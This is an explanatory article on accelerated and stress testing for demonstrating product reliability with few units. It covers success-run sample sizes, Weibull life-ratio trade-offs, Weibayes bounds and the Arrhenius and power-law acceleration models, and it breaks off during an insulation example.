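# Accelerated and stress testing as a way to demonstrate reliability with few units

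## Why a small test needs an added assumption

Reliability engineers use accelerated testing to learn from a short test how a product will hold up over a long life. They run a sample of the product for longer, more often or under harsher conditions than its owners will, and then use a statistical model to estimate how it will perform in normal use. They do this because direct observation usually takes too long. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite whose schedule may leave only eight months to test components that must then work for 10 or 15 years. Few of those components would fail in eight months of normal use, even if the design had a serious weakness that showed up in year six.

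*Validating Product Reliability*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, opens with an example of the same difficulty. The developers of a new washing-machine motor have six months, before full-scale production starts, to show that at least 97% of such motors will run for 10 years without failure.

Each motor on the test bench is a unit. Its reliability, R, is the probability that it survives its required life under stated conditions, so here R is the share of motors that last ten years in people's homes. The use conditions are the number of loads a week, the weight of the laundry, the mains voltage, and the heat and damp of the room in those homes. Stress means any test condition harsher than these, such as a hotter room or a higher voltage, that makes motors fail sooner or more often.

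Engineers also separate the failure mode, which is the form a failure takes, from the failure mechanism, which is the process that produces it. If a motor stops because of a short circuit, the short circuit is the mode. The mechanism could be a conducting filament that grew across the insulation, or insulation that turned brittle with heat. The distinction matters in testing because a stress such as extra heat may speed up one of the mechanisms that cause short circuits without affecting another.

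### The success-run test

The most direct demonstration needs no model of ageing or stress. The developers run each of n motors through ten years' worth of use and accept the design only if none fails. This success-run test, also called a zero-failure test, is one kind of reliability demonstration test. *Planning Life Tests For Reliability Demonstration* (Meeker, Hahn and Doganaksoy, 2004) describes the general method, in which the results give a lower confidence bound on reliability and the demonstration succeeds if that bound reaches the target.

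The number of units follows from a short calculation. If each unit survives with probability R, independently of the others, then all n survive with probability Rⁿ. A design that is worse than the requirement can still pass by luck, but its chance of doing so is below Rⁿ. A plan has confidence C if a product worse than R would pass with probability at most 1 − C. So the planner needs enough units to bring Rⁿ down to 1 − C, and taking logarithms gives

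n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

which the planner rounds up to a whole unit. For 95% reliability at 95% confidence the formula gives 58.4, and for 99% reliability at the same confidence it gives 298.1, as Luko and Neubauer (2021) list in *Building on Reliability*. The tests therefore take 59 and 299 units. The washing-machine motor, with its target of 97%, would take 99 motors at 95% confidence.

ASTM's *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021), from the international standards organisation, tabulates the common cases:

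| Reliability to demonstrate | Units at 90% confidence | Units at 95% confidence | Units at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 | 459 |

Raising the confidence level from 90% to 99% only doubles the number of units needed, but raising the reliability to be demonstrated from 90% to 99% multiplies it by about ten. Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability multiplies it by about ten again, to 2,995 units at 95% confidence.

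Confidence in this sense is a property of the test plan. It limits how often a bad design passes, and is not the probability that the tested design is good. The limit also means that a product that only just meets the requirement passes with probability 1 − C, or 5% of the time in a 95% plan. To have an even chance of testing 99 motors without a failure, the developers need a true reliability of about 99.3%, well above the 97% they want to show. Planners can make the test easier to pass by allowing a failure or two, but then they need more units. In the ASTM guide, allowing one failure raises the number of units needed to show 95% reliability at 95% confidence from 59 to 93.

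The same formula also gives a bound on the probability of failure, p = 1 − R, after n trials without a failure. The upper 95% limit is the value of p that would give such a run a probability of only 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is very close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the limit is roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, credit it to Louis (1981) and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), and call it very accurate for large n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for samples above 30. A surgeon with 300 operations and no severed bile duct can put the risk below about 1% with 95% confidence.

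If the developers have only five motors and all five complete the test, the result demonstrates a reliability of just 55% at 95% confidence. It demonstrates the 97% target with only 14% confidence. These figures use the exact formula because the rule of three is too rough for so small a sample. Even if the design loses 13% of its motors within ten years, more than four times the permitted share, all five motors would still complete the test about half the time.

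Another way to measure the evidence is to compare that bad design with one that exactly meets the target. Five clean motors are about 1.7 times as probable under the 97% design as under the 87% design, so an engineer who started out undecided should lean only slightly toward the 97% design. With 99 clean motors, the ratio is above 40,000.

However they are analyzed, five survivals cannot support a stronger conclusion without information from outside the sample. Bayesian statisticians add this information openly through an informative prior, a term in the title of the paper by Winkler and colleagues. The prior is a probability distribution for p that the analyst writes down before the test, based on earlier knowledge. Accelerated testing also uses outside knowledge, but in the form of a model of how the product ages and responds to stress.

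### Three ways to get more from a test

Engineers can run each unit past its required life, use it more often than a customer would, or raise the stress.

Running the test longer is the simplest option to arrange, at least when the required life is short. A pump that must last 1,000 hours can run on the bench for 2,000. But if a motor must last ten years and the project has only six months to spare, running the test longer at a normal pace doesn't help.

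Running the machines more often shortens the test, because most washing machines stand idle for most of the week. Escobar and Meeker report that a washing-machine agitator bearing has a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, or 16 a day, the median falls to roughly 10 months. Doganaksoy, Meeker and Hahn (2021), in *Achieving Product Reliability*, estimate that three months of continuous running can equal about five years of home use. At that rate, six months of testing covers the motor's ten years.

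This conversion is the easiest to defend because it mostly involves counting loads. But according to Escobar and Meeker, it holds only if the faster pace doesn't change the distribution of cycles to failure. A motor that never cools between loads may run hotter than it would at home, and one that never stands idle in a damp cellar has less time to rust. ReliaSoft's *Introduction to Accelerated Life Testing*, a reference from a maker of reliability software, gives computer servers as an example of a product the method doesn't work for, because they already run more or less continuously and have no idle time to remove.

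When cutting idle time can't shorten a test enough, the remaining option is to raise the stress. Heat and humidity speed up the chemical reactions behind certain failure mechanisms, such as the weakening of an adhesive bond. Higher voltage or pressure can also cause failure by exceeding a unit's remaining strength.

Faster use shortens the developers' test but does not reduce the number of motors they need. Six months of continuous running gives them ten years' worth of experience on each motor, but under the success-run formula they still need 99 motors. To use fewer, they would have to run each motor for several lifetimes. Suppose they also heat the motors and have reason to believe that heat makes them age three times as fast. Six months then represents thirty years, and they can use a model of ageing to convert the extra twenty years into a smaller number of motors. Each of these steps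 depends on an assumption that the test itself did not establish.

### The three assumptions

One assumption is about how the risk of failure changes with age. Without it, a motor that survives thirty years counts for no more than one that survives ten, because the success-run formula counts only whether each unit lasted the required life. ASTM distinguishes three patterns. Risk can fall with age when some units leave the factory with faults that soon show, stay constant when failures come from random outside shocks such as voltage spikes, or rise when parts wear or fatigue.

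If the risk of failure rises with age, a motor is more likely to fail in later decades than in the first, so one that survives them probably had little risk of failing early. Long tests of a few units are then very informative. They are much less informative if the risk falls, because the failures that matter happen early and a test needs many units to reveal them. Engineers usually describe the pattern with the Weibull distribution, a family of lifetime curves whose shape parameter, β, they must assume when they plan the test. Luko and Neubauer expect them to take the value from company records or from industry experience with the same type of failure.

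Another assumption concerns how stress changes life. Engineers express this change as an acceleration factor, which is life at use conditions divided by life under stress. For the heated motors, "three times as fast" means an acceleration factor of 3. Engineers can't calculate this factor from a result at one high temperature alone because, as ReliaSoft remarks, there are infinitely many ways to map a single point at high stress to a point at use conditions. They need a model to narrow these down. When they understand the failure mechanism well, they can base the model on physics or chemistry. Otherwise, they may use a curve that fits the data, but Escobar and Meeker warn that such a curve can fit excellently over the tested range and still give nonsense outside it.

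The remaining assumption is that stress causes the same failures as use. An acceleration factor describes a particular failure mechanism, so it doesn't apply to a motor that failed in some other way. Heat might melt a plastic clip that never gets hot in normal use, which would make a sound motor look bad. The test can also miss failures that use would cause, which is worse for a demonstration. If heat dries out the moisture that would have corroded a contact, the motor passes the test and the contact corrodes later in a customer's home.

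Engineers check for this by opening up the units. *Reliability Assessment By Use-Rate Acceleration* (Doganaksoy, Hahn and Meeker, 2007) describes a new washing-machine motor whose designers had already shaken, overheated and overloaded a few prototypes to find and remove weaknesses. Four motors still failed. Physical examination pointed to a manufacturing defect as the cause, and the engineers also took apart a sample of the motors that had not failed. The ASTM guide associates this kind of cause with early failures and a falling risk, so the defect also bears on the assumption about ageing. It also suggests some caution about five hand-picked prototypes, because they may all come from one carefully made batch, whereas the formula treats them as independent draws from everything the factory will make.

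Those four failures were useful because failure times at several stress levels let an engineer estimate an acceleration factor and see whether the risk rises with age, and broken parts let the engineer identify the mechanism. A success-run test in which nothing fails provides neither failure times nor broken parts. *Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration*, a textbook chapter, notes that such tests are generally accelerated and that, with only one test, engineers have to assume the acceleration law. The smallest and cheapest demonstrations therefore depend most on the three assumptions and provide the least evidence for checking them. This is tolerable for a motor similar to ones used for decades, but much less so for a new kind of product.

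Accelerated testing is hard to apply to software. Most software does not degrade with time, as Doganaksoy and colleagues note in their 2021 book; its faults are there from the start and can stay hidden until a specific set of inputs or a heavy load exposes them. Testers can also run an AI model on inputs where failures are likelier than in ordinary use, and so see more failures for the same effort. But no law of chemistry or wear relates the failure rate on those inputs to the rate in ordinary use, and it is unclear what, if anything, could replace the acceleration factor in converting one to the other.

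## Trading test time for units with the Weibull distribution

With the Weibull distribution, engineers can calculate how much more evidence a motor provides by surviving three lifetimes on the bench instead of one. The distribution gives the probability that a unit still works at age t as

R(t) = exp[−(t/η)^β]

The characteristic life, η, sets the time scale. When t equals η, the exponent is −1 whatever the value of β, so 63.2% of units have failed by that age. The failure rate among surviving units is proportional to t^(β−1), so the shape parameter, β, controls how that rate changes with age.

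If β is below 1, the failure rate falls with age, as when a few badly soldered motors fail in their first weeks. If β is 1, the rate is constant, as when only lightning strikes on the power line destroy motors.

When β is above 1, the failure rate rises with age, as it does when a bearing wears. ASTM gives a β of 1.5 to 2 for spalling, in which flakes of metal break away from a bearing's surface. For high-cycle fatigue in aerospace parts, where cracks grow under very many small load changes, it gives 4.5 to 6. Each time the age doubles, the rate doubles if β is 2 and rises sixteenfold if β is 5.

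### From longer tests to fewer units

Let T be the required life and R the reliability that the developers want to demonstrate, so that R = exp[−(T/η)^β]. Each unit runs for the equivalent of L required lives at use conditions, where L is called the life ratio.

Each unit now has to reach the age LT. Replacing T with LT multiplies the exponent by L^β, so the unit's probability of surviving becomes R^(L^β). If the units fail independently, all n survive with probability R^(n × L^β). As in the ordinary success-run test, the planner sets this equal to 1 − C and takes logarithms:

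n = ln(1 − C) / (L^β ln R)

The characteristic life η cancels out, so the planner needs a value for β but not for η. One unit that survives L lives provides the same evidence of reliability as L^β units that each survive one life.

For 95% reliability at 95% confidence, a test lasting one life needs 59 units. If the developers run each unit for two lives and β is 2, each unit counts as four. The formula then gives 14.6, the value Luko and Neubauer list, so the test needs 15 units. The washing-machine developers, who needed 99 motors for their 97% target, would need 11 if each ran for three lives and β were 2, or four if β were 3. The five motors in the earlier example would be enough if each ran for three lives and β were at least 2.7.

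When β is above 1, testing fewer units for longer also reduces the total running time. ASTM works through a plan for a mechanical safety device that must show 90% reliability at 1,000 minutes with 90% confidence, where β is 1.5 and the plan allows one failure. With 38 units, each runs for about 990 minutes, or some 37,600 minutes in all, while with six units, each runs for 3,581 minutes, or about 21,500 in all.

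Each unit is more likely to fail in the longer test. In ASTM's six-unit plan, a unit from a product that only just meets the requirement has about a 51% chance of failing. But fewer units are tested, so if the assumed β is correct, the chance of passing the whole test stays about the same. A product with a true reliability of 99% has about a 55% chance of passing either the plan with 59 units for one life or the plan with 15 units for two.

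### When the assumed β is wrong

Suppose the developers test 15 units for two lives each because they believe β is 2, but the risk of failure is constant, so β is 1. Each unit then counts as two instead of four, and the test is equivalent to testing 30 units for one life. A product with exactly 95% reliability passes with probability 0.95^30, or 21.5%, so the test has 78.5% confidence instead of 95%. Passing without failures would not show that the assumed β was wrong. At 95% confidence, the test demonstrates a reliability of only 90.5%.

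The number of units needed for 95% reliability at 95% confidence depends on β and L as follows:

| Assumed β | Half a life (L = 0.5) | One life (L = 1) | Two lives (L = 2) | Three lives (L = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83 | 59 | 42 | 34 |
| 1 | 117 | 59 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 234 | 59 | 15 | 7 |
| 3 | 468 | 59 | 8 | 3 |

If the test lasts exactly as long as the required life, the assumed β doesn't affect the number of units needed. If the test is longer, a low assumed β is cautious because it calls for more units. If the test is shorter, a high assumed β is cautious. A high β means that most failures come late, so a test that stops halfway through the required life ends before most of them would occur.

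The choice of β can change the result substantially. In JMP's *Weibayes Example for Data with No Failures*, 30 units have run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the analyst wants the probability of failure by 2,000 hours. The analyst assumes a β of 1.5, which puts the 95% upper confidence limit on that probability at about 25%. With the same data, a β of 1 would give 18%, and a β of 3 would give 55%.

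For a product that wears out, assuming constant risk (a β of 1) is conservative only if the test is longer than the required life. ASTM describes the assumption as common practice when validating a new product, and calls it conservative because wear-out would take less testing to demonstrate. In its own table of plans, however, a test of half the required life needs 75 units at a β of 1 and 296 at a β of 3.

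In *On the Performance of Weibull Life Tests*, a paper for the US National Research Council, Samaniego and Chong (1999) studied what happens when engineers apply test plans built for constant failure risk to products with Weibull lifetimes. The plans came from a Defense Department handbook and, unlike success-run tests, use the failure times. One plan tests whether a product's mean life is 1,000 hours or only 500, and is designed for a 10% chance of error in each direction. If every unit runs until it fails and β is above 1, errors are less frequent than intended.

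The result is very different if the engineers save time by putting 28 units on test and stopping at the 14th failure. Samaniego and Chong report 1961 calculations by Zelen and Dannemiller for this case. A product with a mean life of only 500 hours passes 46% of the time when β is 1.5, and 98.5% of the time when β is 3. A product passes or fails based on its total running time per failure. When parts wear out, most of the 28 units run for hundreds of hours before the 14th failure, so the running time per failure is well above the true mean life.

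Planning for wear-out from the start avoids this error and saves units. When β is known and every unit runs to failure, Samaniego and Chong find typical savings in test resources of 20–30% at a β of 1.2, 60–70% at a β of 2 and 70–90% at a β of 3. For example, the plan for distinguishing 1,000 hours from 500 needs four units instead of 15 when β is 2.

To trade test time for units, the planner needs only a reliable lower bound on β, not its exact value. But if the risk of failure falls with age (β below 1), a valid plan needs more units than the constant-risk plan. With a β of 0.5, for example, a plan for distinguishing a life of 1,000 hours from one of 250 needs 15 units instead of four.

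### The Weibayes bound

The formula for n assumes that every unit runs for the same time, but running times often differ because some units join the test late or have already spent different lengths of time in service. Engineers then use Weibayes analysis, which turns the running times of unfailed units into a lower bound on the characteristic life. In *Weibull Analysis Handbook*, Abernethy, Breneman and colleagues (1983) present it among methods that they and others had developed at the aircraft-engine maker Pratt & Whitney.

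The derivation follows the same steps as before. If unit i has run for a time t_i, the probability that no unit has failed is exp[−Σ(t_i/η)^β]. A short characteristic life makes a clean record unlikely. The bound is the value of η at which the probability of such a record is exactly 1 − C:

η_L = [Σt_i^β / (−ln(1 − C))]^(1/β)

Luko and Neubauer give an example with six units that ran for between 250 and 750 cycles without failing. With a β of 2 and 90% confidence, the characteristic life is at least 878 cycles, which corresponds to a reliability of about 91% at 275 cycles. The formula squares the times when β is 2, so the unit that ran for 750 cycles contributes nine times as much to the sum as the one that ran for 250. The result again depends on the assumed β. The same six records demonstrate only 81% reliability at 275 cycles with a β of 1, and 96% with a β of 3.

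The bound can also lie far beyond any age the units have reached. ReliaWiki's *1P-Weibull with Zero Failure Data* uses a textbook example from Meeker and Escobar in which 64 units had run for times between 500 and 4,000 without a failure. With a β of 2, the formula gives a 95% lower bound of about 10,250 on the characteristic life, more than twice the age of the oldest unit. The extrapolation past 4,000 relies on the assumed shape of the curve.

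*An Overview of Weibull Analysis* (Abernethy, 2023) describes redesign as a typical use. A part has failed in service, engineers change it, and they want to know how many new parts to test, and for how long, to be confident that the problem is gone. They already have a β from the old failures, which they can use if the new part would fail in the same way, only later. If the redesign replaces a metal part with a plastic one, the old β is of little use for the new part.

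### Plans that allow failures

A longer test also reduces the number of units needed when the plan allows a few failures. A unit with reliability R survives the test with probability R^(L^β), and the planner chooses enough units that a product with reliability below R has at most a 1 − C chance of staying within the permitted number of failures. In ASTM's plans for the safety device, doubling the test from 1,000 to 2,000 minutes cuts the number of units from 22 to 8 if no failures are allowed, from 38 to 14 if one is allowed, and from 52 to 19 if two are allowed.

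*Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing* (2023) compares such plans for parts of artificial heart valves. Allowing one fracture raises the number of parts needed to demonstrate 90% reliability at 95% confidence from 29 to 46. The paper nevertheless recommends running parts until they fracture, since only a fracture shows how and where the part breaks.

### Where β comes from

A test without failures provides no estimate of β. The probability of no failures is exp[−Σ(t_i/η)^β], and for any β, a large enough η brings this arbitrarily close to 1. A falling, constant or rising risk of failure can therefore explain the result equally well. Estimating β requires failure times because β determines how widely they spread relative to their mean. ASTM gives a standard deviation equal to the mean at a β of 1, about half the mean at 2 and 28% of it at 4.

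Tests to failure are the most direct source for estimating β. In Samaniego and Chong's simulations, analysts who estimated β from the failure times did nearly as well as those who knew the true value, provided that β was above 1 and most units ran to failure. However, Abernethy and colleagues illustrate in their handbook that estimates of β from small samples tend to be too high, which is unsafe when the test is longer than the required life.

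The value of β can also come from an earlier product. Nelson, a statistician at General Electric, derived confidence limits that treat β as known and recommended them when there are few or no failures and similar data can supply β. ReliaSoft's *Design of Reliability Tests* plans a zero-failure test of ten projector bulbs using a β of 4.22 from earlier tests of the same bulb. The bulbs must show 90% reliability at 500 hours with 80% confidence. By the formula above, each bulb needs to run for about 553 hours, whereas a 500-hour test would need 16 bulbs. If engineers know little about β, ReliaSoft suggests trying several values and keeping the most conservative plan.

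Handbooks and published studies also give ranges of β for common types of failure, such as ASTM's figures for bearings and fatigue, but these ranges can be too wide for planning a small test. The magazine Electronics Cooling cites a study that found β values of 3 to 6 for electronic components under repeated heating and cooling. A test over two lives to show 95% reliability at 95% confidence needs eight units if β is 3 and one if β is 6. According to the magazine, β depends on the component, the test and how consistently the factory builds the product.

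A test plan can also account for uncertainty about β. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) gives β a prior distribution instead of a single value and plans to run every unit to failure. The planner then chooses the smallest sample that gives a specified probability of a successful demonstration, averaged over the prior. However, running every unit to failure gives up much of the time saving that makes zero-failure tests attractive.

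Each of these sources gives β for one kind of failure, but a product can fail in several ways. Abernethy warns against fitting one Weibull curve to a whole system such as a diesel engine. Mixing the kinds of failure tends to give a β close to 1, which hides both the early failures and the wear-out.

The same problem affects long tests of a few units. Suppose four washing-machine motors each survive a test equivalent to three ten-year lives. If bearing failures have a β of 3, the result demonstrates, with 95% confidence, that at least 97% of motors will run for one life without a bearing failure. If solder failures have a β of 0.5, the same result demonstrates, at the same confidence, only that at least about 65% will run for one life without a solder failure.

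### Failure-free periods in fatigue

The Weibull distribution described so far allows a unit to fail at any age, however young. Some mechanisms physically cannot cause failure that early. Abernethy's example is a roller bearing with an unbalanced roller, which must turn many times before its wobble destroys the cage that holds the rollers. A three-parameter Weibull distribution adds a failure-free period, t₀, and replaces t with t − t₀ for later ages.

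Engineers who extend test times to save units use the two-parameter Weibull distribution almost exclusively. In *Accelerated Reliability Demonstration Methods Based on Three-Parameter Weibull Distribution*, Wei, Mandapati and colleagues (2017) argue that the three-parameter form, which adds a threshold, is more appropriate for fatigue. Large samples of fatigue data from many sources fit this form better, so they derive new test plans from it.

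The choice can change the number of units considerably. Suppose t₀ is half the required life, β is 2 and each unit runs for two lives. The time at risk is three times as long in the test as in the required life, instead of twice as long, so each unit counts as nine instead of four. For 95% reliability at 95% confidence, the test needs seven units instead of 15. In practice the difference is often smaller, because data fitted with a failure-free period usually give a lower β.

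An engineer who assumes a failure-free period that doesn't exist makes the same kind of error as one who assumes too high a β. Seven units run for two lives, with a β of 2 and no failure-free period, give only 76% confidence. A test with no failures can't show whether the failure-free period exists, because either model can produce that result. Abernethy advises using the two-parameter form unless there are at least 20 failures, because fewer are not enough to distinguish reliably between the candidate distributions. Developers who can spare only a handful of units of a new product will rarely have that many failures.

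### How far to extend a test

Electronics Cooling recommends that engineers generally not extend a test by more than about 40% to save units. The advice comes from two versions of an article on how to justify testing fewer units by testing them more severely. In one example, a standard requires 32 components to survive 500 cycles of heating and cooling, but only 20 are available. With a β of 5, about 550 cycles would make up for the missing 12, an extension of only 10%. With a β of 3, doubling the test would in theory cut the sample from 32 components to three. (The articles use a slightly different success-run formula, and the one used here gives four.)

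Electronics Cooling calls the larger reduction dangerous for two reasons. A longer test may cause failures through a mechanism that would not appear in a shorter one and has nothing to do with the requirement. It also magnifies any error in β. If the planner's β is too high by 1, each unit tested for L lives counts for only 1/L of what the plan assumed, a loss of 29% at 1.4 lives, 50% at two and 67% at three.

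Suppose a planner wants to demonstrate 95% reliability with 95% confidence and assumes a β of 3 when the true value is 2. Testing 22 units for 1.4 lives each still gives 89% confidence, but confidence falls to 81% with eight units and two lives, and to 75% with three units and three lives. The 40% limit is a rule of thumb and the articles offer no test data for it, but these figures suggest that staying within it keeps the effect of a plausible error in β tolerable. A planner with a well-established β for a familiar failure mechanism could reasonably exceed the limit.

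The plan to run four washing-machine motors for three lives each goes far beyond the limit. If β is 2 instead of 3, confidence in the 97% target drops from 95% to 67%. Heating the motors to reach thirty years of ageing in six months would not reduce this loss, because equivalent time gained through stress enters the formula the same way as time on the bench.

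## Acceleration factors and how they are estimated

The heated motors' thirty years of ageing is based on an assumed acceleration factor (AF) of 3. Engineers can find the AF most easily when the test only speeds up use. In Escobar and Meeker's washing-machine bearing example, the test runs at 14 times the normal pace. If a bearing lasts for the same number of loads at either pace, it fails in one-fourteenth of the time, so the AF is 14.

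The same division applies to every bearing. One that would have failed after seven years at home fails after six months on the bench. Statisticians call this the scale-accelerated model:

T(stress) = T(use) / AF

Here T(use) is the age at which a unit would fail at use conditions, and T(stress) is the age at which the same unit would fail on test. Stress multiplies the speed of ageing by a constant and changes nothing else. If lives follow a Weibull distribution, the probability of surviving to time t under stress is

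R_stress(t) = exp[−(AF × t/η)^β]

The characteristic life falls from η to η/AF, and the shape β stays the same. An engineer can therefore multiply the hours on test by AF and divide by the required life to get the life ratio L used in the last section.

The acceleration factor (AF) is the ratio of life in use to life under stress. It equals the ratio of the failure rate under stress to the rate in use only when the Weibull shape parameter β is 1. At the same age, the failure rate under stress is AF^β times the rate in use, so if β is 2, motors that age three times as fast under stress have nine times the failure rate.

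Engineers can check the model if units fail at more than one stress level. According to NIST's handbook chapter *Assessing Product Reliability*, the failure times from each level should fall on roughly parallel lines on Weibull paper if the model holds. This does not always happen, and Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Accelerated life testing* describes a more general model in which stress changes the shape of the life distribution as well as its scale, so no single factor converts test time to use time. Metal fatigue often behaves this way, with lives more widely spread at low stress than at high stress. Escobar and Meeker prefer to allow for this changing spread even when a data set gives only weak evidence of it, because assuming a constant spread can make parts look safer at low stress than they are.

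Even a simple count of loads can give the wrong acceleration factor. Some parts of copying machines last for more copies when the machine prints faster, so the ratio of printing speeds overstates how much the test shortens their lives. In such cases, engineers often raise the ratio to a power p, which they estimate by testing at two or more speeds. If p were 0.9 for the bearing, its acceleration factor would be about 10.8 instead of 14.

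### Temperature and the Arrhenius relation

Heat speeds up chemical reactions because molecules need a minimum energy to react, and the share of molecules with that much energy grows quickly as the temperature rises. The minimum is the activation energy, Ea, which electronics engineers measure in electronvolts (eV). In the Arrhenius relation, the rate of a reaction is proportional to exp[−Ea/(kT)], where T is now the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15) and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin. Dividing the rate at the test temperature by the rate in use gives the acceleration factor:

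AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_stress)]

To get from the speed of a reaction to the life of a part, Escobar and Meeker use a simple model of chemical decay. Damage approaches a final level D∞ at a rate r, so that D(t) = D∞[1 − exp(−rt)], and the part fails when damage reaches a level D_f. Solving for the failure time gives

t = −(1/r) ln(1 − D_f/D∞)

The time to failure is inversely proportional to the reaction rate, r. If heat makes the reaction 20 times as fast, the part fails in one-twentieth of the time, whatever amount of damage counts as failure. So if a single reaction of this kind causes the failure, the scale-accelerated model follows from the chemistry.

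Most parts degrade in several steps, each with its own activation energy. The formula can work well if one slow step controls the overall pace. Escobar and Meeker call this a strong assumption that engineers can rarely verify completely, and they prefer the name "quasi-activation energy" for the resulting constant. If two reactions with different activation energies both contribute to the damage, heat speeds up one more than the other and the formula no longer describes the total. But the formula has a long record in some applications, and they quote Nelson's remark that engineers should suspect the data when motor-insulation data don't fit it.

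The acceleration factor depends exponentially on Ea, so modest differences in Ea change it greatly. Between 25°C and 125°C, NIST calculates an acceleration factor of 133 if Ea is 0.5 eV and 17,597 if it is 1.0 eV. Both values are within the typical range NIST gives, which runs from 0.3 or 0.4 eV to 1.5 eV, depending on the mechanism and the materials. Even when engineers have experience with a product, they may know Ea only roughly. Escobar and Meeker give the example of an adhesive-bonded power element for use at 50°C, with an Ea between 0.4 and 0.6 eV. A test at 120°C would speed up its ageing by a factor of 13 to 46.

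Henry Eyring's later theory adds another temperature term to the rate, usually a low power of T. For a failure in the metal layer of an electronic device, with an Ea of 1.2 eV, a test at 160°C and use at 90°C, the extra term raises the acceleration factor from 491 to 586. The difference is smaller in practice because fitting the Eyring formula to test data gives a different estimate of Ea, which offsets much of the extra term. Most engineers therefore use the simpler Arrhenius formula.

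### Voltage, humidity and temperature swings

For voltage and mechanical load, engineers mostly use an inverse power law, in which life falls as a fixed power of the stress. *Likelihood-Based Regression for Weibull Accelerated Life Testing Model Under Censored Data* (2026) describes this law and the Arrhenius relation as the two most common in accelerated life testing. Several other formulas combine or adapt them:

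| Stress | Acceleration factor | Typical failure mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_stress)] | Chemical reaction, diffusion |
| Voltage or load | (stress on test / stress in use)^n | Breakdown of insulation, fatigue |
| Humidity and temperature (Peck) | (humidity on test / humidity in use)^n × Arrhenius factor | Corrosion, moisture damage in plastic packages |
| Temperature swings (Coffin–Manson) | (swing on test / swing in use)^n | Cracks from repeated expansion and contraction |
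| Current density and temperature (Black) | (current density on test / current density in use)^n × Arrhenius factor | Movement of metal atoms in thin conductors |

The exponent n plays the same part as Ea, and it differs from row to row and from material to material. Escobar and Meeker give the example of a new mica insulation for electrical generators, designed for 120 volts per millimetre. Engineers tested 75 samples at five levels between 170 and 220 volts per millimetre. The results gave an exponent of about 9, so ageing at 170 volts per millimetre was about 23 times as fast as in use. With an exponent of 7 it would be 11 times as fast, and with 11 it would be 46 times as fast.

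Humidity tests usually also raise the temperature. In *Accelerated Life Testing (ALT)*, Maghsoodloo works through a test of microelectronic circuits at 85°C and 85% relative humidity, for use at 40°C and 60%. With constants that Peck published in 1986 (a humidity exponent of 2.7 and an activation energy of 0.79 eV), the acceleration factor is 101. With a textbook's rounder values of 3 and 0.9 eV, it is 188. The circuits lasted an average of 800 hours in the test, equivalent to about 9 years of use with Peck's constants or 17 with the textbook's.

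Temperature swings cause damage because materials expand and contract by different amounts, which strains the joints between them. The number of cycles to failure falls as a power of the size of the swing, and Escobar and Meeker cite exponents of about 2 for some metals and 5 for the plastic that encloses integrated circuits. Doubling the swing therefore cuts the cycles to failure to a quarter for those metals and to 1/32 for the plastic. A solder joint and a plastic case on the same circuit board would need different acceleration factors for the same test.

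When two stresses act independently, engineers multiply their factors. For the washing-machine motors, continuous running contributed a factor of 20 and heat a factor of 3, so the test ran 60 times faster than normal use and reached the equivalent of thirty years. NIST reports that multiplying works at least approximately for most published examples, although in principle the effect of heat can depend on the voltage or humidity.

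### Estimating the factor from failures

To estimate Ea or n, engineers run units at several stress levels until enough of them fail. They then fit the distribution of lives and its dependence on stress together, as one model. For a Weibull distribution and the Arrhenius relation, the model is

ln η = a + Ea/(kT)

with the same β at every temperature. On a graph of ln η against 1/(kT), this is a straight line with slope Ea. The unknowns are a, Ea and β, and the fit uses all the units at once. In an example from ReliaSoft's *Appendix B*, the four units tested at 20 volts and the 15 tested at 36 volts form a single sample of 19.

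The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed results most probable. A unit that fails at time t contributes its probability density at t, written f(t). A unit still running when the test stops contributes R(t), the probability of lasting at least that long. The analyst chooses the values that maximise

Σ ln f(t_i) over failed units + Σ ln R(t_i) over unfailed units

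Leaving out the unfailed units would bias the result, because the analyst would be discarding the longest lives.

Escobar and Meeker describe a test of an electronic device intended for use at 10°C. None of the 30 units tested at 10°C failed, but 10 of 100 failed at 40°C, 9 of 20 at 60°C, and 14 of 15 at 80°C. The 33 failures at the higher temperatures show how life depends on temperature. The 30 survivors could not have supplied the slope of that relationship by themselves, but they help constrain the fitted line, because their survival would be improbable if the line put life at 10°C too low.

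Engineers can demonstrate reliability with a fit like this instead of a count of survivors. In *Accelerated Life Testing*, an example from the software maker HBK, a manufacturer must show with 90% confidence that 90% of its components will last 1,000 hours at 300 kelvin, or 27°C. The engineers record failure times at 353, 373 and 393 kelvin. The fit gives an Ea of 0.465 eV and, with 90% confidence, at least 1,161 hours in use before a tenth of the components fail. The components therefore meet the requirement with a 16% margin, provided that the Arrhenius relation holds from 353 kelvin down to 300.

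The number of failures matters more than the number of units. According to NIST, the width of a confidence interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of failures, so a test in which five of ten units fail is more informative than one in which two of 1,000 do. Higher stress produces more failures but is further from use conditions, and a good plan has to balance the two. In *A General Simulation-Based Optimisation Framework for Multipoint Constant-Stress Accelerated Life Tests*, McGrath and Burke (2025) used simulation to search for the best way to divide 100 units among stress levels when log life falls linearly with stress. Their best plan put 82 units at a low stress, where nearly all would still fail before the test ended, and 18 at the highest stress available. An example from the software maker Minitab, for use at 45°C, puts 63 units at 85°C, four at 105°C and 33 at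 125°C.

McGrath and Burke's plan is the best only if the line is straight. Engineers can't check this with only two stress levels, because a straight line passes through any two points. If they doubt the assumed relation, they need at least a third level, which makes the estimate slightly less precise.

### How uncertainty grows with distance

Maghsoodloo analyses a test of motor insulation intended for use at 180°C. Engineers ran ten units to failure at each of four temperatures. Average life was 8,782 hours at 190°C, 2,638 at 220°C, 1,581 at 240°C and 1,116 at 260°C. The fitted line gives an Ea of 0.65 eV and a typical life of about 11,460 hours at 180°C.

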